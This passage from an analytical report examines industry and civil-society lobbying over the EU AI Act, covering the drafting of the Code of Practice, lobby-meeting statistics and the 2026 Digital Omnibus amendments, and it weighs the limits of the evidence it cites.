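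Attempts to measure success directly are much weaker. Loehr's master's thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (2022), used computer-assisted text analysis to study how interest groups shaped the Act through the consultation, and found that the smaller civil society coalition had more success than expected. The thesis appeared before Parliament or the Council had adopted a position, so it cannot show which side had more success in the final text. Similar wording in a submission and the Act would not prove influence either, since a lobbyist and an official may reach the same view independently.

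Texts may also be a poor guide to what lobbyists want. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used a language model to score the concern about AI expressed in 348 consultation submissions, then compared the scores with the same respondents' survey answers. The correlations were very weak, between 0.03 and 0.18. On a scale from 0 to 5, business associations appeared about one point more concerned in their texts than in the survey. A study that relies on such texts could place industry closer to civil society than its survey answers do, and miss some of the conflict between them. Loehr used a different technique, so this result is a reason to treat the thesis with caution but does not refute it.

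Research on other EU laws gives some reason to doubt that industry usually wins. *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examines 70 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful than citizen groups at getting the outcomes it wanted, perhaps because so many of the proposals aimed to protect consumers or the environment. The AI Act partly fits this pattern, since it imposed new duties on companies. But the study compares citizen groups with business, whereas most of civil society's demands on surveillance failed because governments opposed them.

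## Access after adoption: the Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

Lobbying on the AI Act continued after the law passed. The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose AI models to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers of these models can meet their duties. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to amend the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The code and the proposal both gave industry and civil society new reasons to seek out officials.

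### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code. They started in September 2024 and took comments from some 1,000 participants in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German watchdog LobbyControl, puts the number of approved organisations at nearly 400.

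Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. But the developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The reported guest list had just over thirty companies, fifteen of them American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

The other 350 or so organisations, among them NGOs, authors' groups and smaller companies, could attend only the working group meetings and the plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, and other participants voted on them. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, usually took the ten most popular. Nobody could unmute themselves or type a comment during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 said that participants could respond to a speaker only with emojis. Sources told the two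 watchdogs that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the developers' workshops, although it had promised to.

Civil society had long asked for its own workshop and got one after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials said only minor changes were still possible. Some of these problems probably came from haste, since the Act required a finished Code by 2 May 2025 and everyone had little time to comment. But short deadlines are harder on an NGO with one person following the process than on a company with a policy team.

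A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that every participant could contribute in the same way. The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a more convincing defence, saying that the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, so the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise".

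The watchdogs also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had large technology companies among its paying members. Sources said the consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, but the investigation contains no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties to industry were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

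### What changed between the drafts

The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers would have to assess and reduce, from additional risks, which they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft sent member states papers arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group, and the third draft put it there.

The experts softened the copyright rules too. The second draft asked developers for "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others, while the third asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The third draft also replaced a prohibition on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a commitment to reasonable efforts. Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would reverse the burden of proof. Authors and publishers wanted stricter rules, and since many publishers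 are businesses, this was partly a dispute within industry.

These changes are better evidence of influence than any count of meetings, because the edits followed specific requests. They do not show that the developers' workshops caused them. The companies also had leverage because the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and a code that the largest developers refused to sign would have been nearly useless. One civil society participant thought that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Holding as many workshops for NGOs would not have removed that incentive. The American government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the Code.

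Civil society groups could also threaten to leave, but with much less effect. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them. The investigation stops at the third draft, so it cannot show which concessions survived in the final Code.

### Meetings since 2024

The watchdogs' next study, from October 2025, counted technology companies' lobby meetings in the first half of that year. There were 146 with the Commission and 232 with MEPs, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Companies often used them to discuss AI regulation and the Code of Practice. The industry's declared lobbying budget had reached €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Ten companies and associations accounted for €49 million of it, according to Euronews (2025).

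These totals don't include a figure for civil society, so they show how active the companies were but not how much better their access was than civil society's. They also cover only part of the lobbying on digital policy. Kergueno found 492 Commission meetings on digital subjects between December 2024 and early April 2025 alone, counting a meeting once for each organisation that attended.

Kergueno's May 2026 analysis for Transparency International EU is the best recent comparison of civil society and industry access. NGOs made up 27 per cent of registered organisations but took part in only 16 per cent of Commission meetings, about half as many meetings per registered organisation as everyone else. The 500 organisations with the most meetings accounted for 47 per cent of the total, and 84 of the top 100 represented corporate interests. The NGOs' lower rate does not prove that officials turned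 them away, because some may register without ever asking for a meeting.

It is tempting to set this 16 per cent beside the 12 per cent of Commission meetings on AI that civil society had in 2023, and to conclude that its access improved. The two figures measure different things:

- The 2023 figure covers meetings on AI. The 2026 figure covers every subject, including the environment, where NGOs are numerous.
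- The 2023 figure covers only the top of the Commission, while the 2026 figure also covers the managers below.
- Corporate Europe Observatory classified the lobbyists itself, while Transparency International EU relied on the register's categories.

A comparison limited to commissioners and their cabinets avoids the second problem and gives the opposite result. The Good Lobby reports that NGOs' share of meetings fell from 22 per cent in the first von der Leyen Commission to 16 per cent, while companies had 40 per cent and trade associations 29 per cent. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) attributes the company and trade association figures to a count by the news service Table.Media of cabinet members' meetings, for which records go back to 2014. Civil society's access to the top of the Commission thus seems to have declined overall, but the figures cover all subjects and don't measure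 access on AI specifically.

A 2026 count by Corporate Europe Observatory is more relevant to the Digital Omnibus because it covers the thirteen commissioners involved in the Commission's wider drive to simplify EU law. According to The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), 84 per cent of their meetings in 2025 were with business and 7.8 per cent with civil society. Valdis Dombrovskis, one of the commissioners leading the drive, had 182 of his 184 meetings with business. But the drive also covers farming, finance and environmental law, so the count cannot show who discussed the AI Act.

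Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and MEPs from the groups furthest to the right since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. Meta may well have changed its strategy, since these groups gained seats and supported deregulation. But when most MEPs could still choose whether to declare meetings, far-right members declared very few, so better reporting must explain some of the increase.

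### How the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act

One half of the Omnibus amends the AI Act, and the other amends data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the ePrivacy rules on cookies. Parliament and the Council hurried the AI half through because the duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They reached a deal on 7 May, Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July.

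Digital-rights groups mostly wanted the EU to leave the law unchanged. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions called for an end to attempts to reopen the AI Act and the data protection rules, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. EDRi warned of "a major rollback of EU digital protections" in a statement that the Business and Human Rights Centre quotes. Industry made more requests, three of which concerned central parts of the Act.

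| Subject | Commission's proposal | What industry groups wanted | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Delay of almost a year and a half for some | Delay until at least a year after standards are ready | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Registration of systems that providers exempt from high-risk duties | Abolish | Abolish | Keep, with fewer details |
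| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Allow for all AI systems | Allow for all AI systems | Allow for all AI systems, if strictly necessary |

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delays the high-risk requirements by sixteen months for uses such as recruitment and education, and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some systems the delay will be permanent, because the Act does not cover a high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect unless its design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch recruitment software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

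The Commission accepted an industry request to let providers that use the Article 6 exception stay out of the public EU database. Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". But Parliament and the Council kept registration, though Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) notes that providers will have to supply less information.

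The amendments also extend several concessions, including lower maximum fines, to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. All small and medium-sized enterprises may now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Unlike the delay, which helps companies of every size, these changes don't directly help Google or Meta.

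Machinery manufacturers also gained. The amendments move AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission has to update with equivalent requirements. Parliament and the Council appear to have added this change themselves. The Commission's proposal, as cited in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), did not list the machinery law among those it would amend.

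The amendments make the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's rapporteurs on the amendments, called the ban on "nudification" apps "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The bans were not among the main demands of the civil society coalitions of 2021 to 2023, so they are weak evidence that those groups had become more influential.

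Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that by July, industry was complaining that the EU's deregulation was too slow, while digital-rights groups were complaining that it went too far.

### Did industry write the proposal?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which compares the Commission's proposals with industry's lobbying papers. It examines eight changes, five to data protection law and three to the AI Act. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), the comparison found that seven of the eight matched the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups. The exception is presumably the weaker rule on automated decisions, which the two watchdogs attribute mainly to insurers.

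For each change, the watchdogs set the Commission's text or a summary of it beside passages from companies and trade associations. They give no rule for what counts as a match, and some pairs are much closer than others. The registration change matches almost exactly, because DOT Europe had asked the Commission to drop the requirement for the same systems it later chose to exempt. Google's request to let developers use sensitive data to counter bias in all AI systems is nearly as close. A proposed limit on people's right to see their own data matches less closely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that took disproportionate effort, but the Commission wrote a rule against people who abuse the right. The German government had also lobbied for that change.

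The figure of seven out of eight also doesn't measure industry's success rate, because the watchdogs chose the eight changes and did not list everything that industry had asked for and failed to get. For instance, Meta wanted a pause in the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act, and DigitalEurope, a trade association, wanted to abolish mandatory registration and the related databases entirely, but the Commission proposed neither. A fairer test would count how many of all industry's requests the Commission granted, and do the same for civil society's.

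Even a complete list of matches between industry requests and the Commission's proposal would not show that lobbying caused the delay. The official reason is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Both problems were real, and the Commission might have proposed a delay without any lobbying. It was also under pressure from the Trump administration and had made competitiveness a priority. The industry passages on the AI Act come from replies to the Commission's public call for feedback, which NGOs could answer too. They show what companies wanted, but not that companies got it through private meetings. The minutes that Commission officials now have to publish may provide better evidence, if they are detailed enough to connect a request with a change in a draft.

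The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson said that civil society, smaller companies and academics had "equal opportunity to provide input", according to Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure as Big Tech Lobbying Targets GDPR* (2026). That accurately describes the public call for feedback, but not meetings with commissioners. The Commission also skipped a full assessment of the package's effects, an omission that the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises as especially problematic where fundamental rights are at stake.

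The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations of this kind, got no answer from Google, Meta or Microsoft, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association declined to comment. DigitalEurope (2026) replied that large technology companies were a small part of its membership, that every member had one vote, and that the watchdogs had attributed positions to it selectively. It did not identify any passage as misquoted. Its reply is a reasonable objection to the claim that "Big Tech" shaped the proposal, but not to the claim that industry did, because machinery makers and energy companies are also industry.

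Of the three AI Act changes, Parliament and the Council kept the delay but set fixed dates, kept the rule on sensitive data but with a stricter condition, and rejected the plan to abolish registration. The five changes to data protection law are still undecided. The member states agreed their position on them only on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*). A week later, Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, accused Germany and Ireland of supporting the technology companies' campaign.
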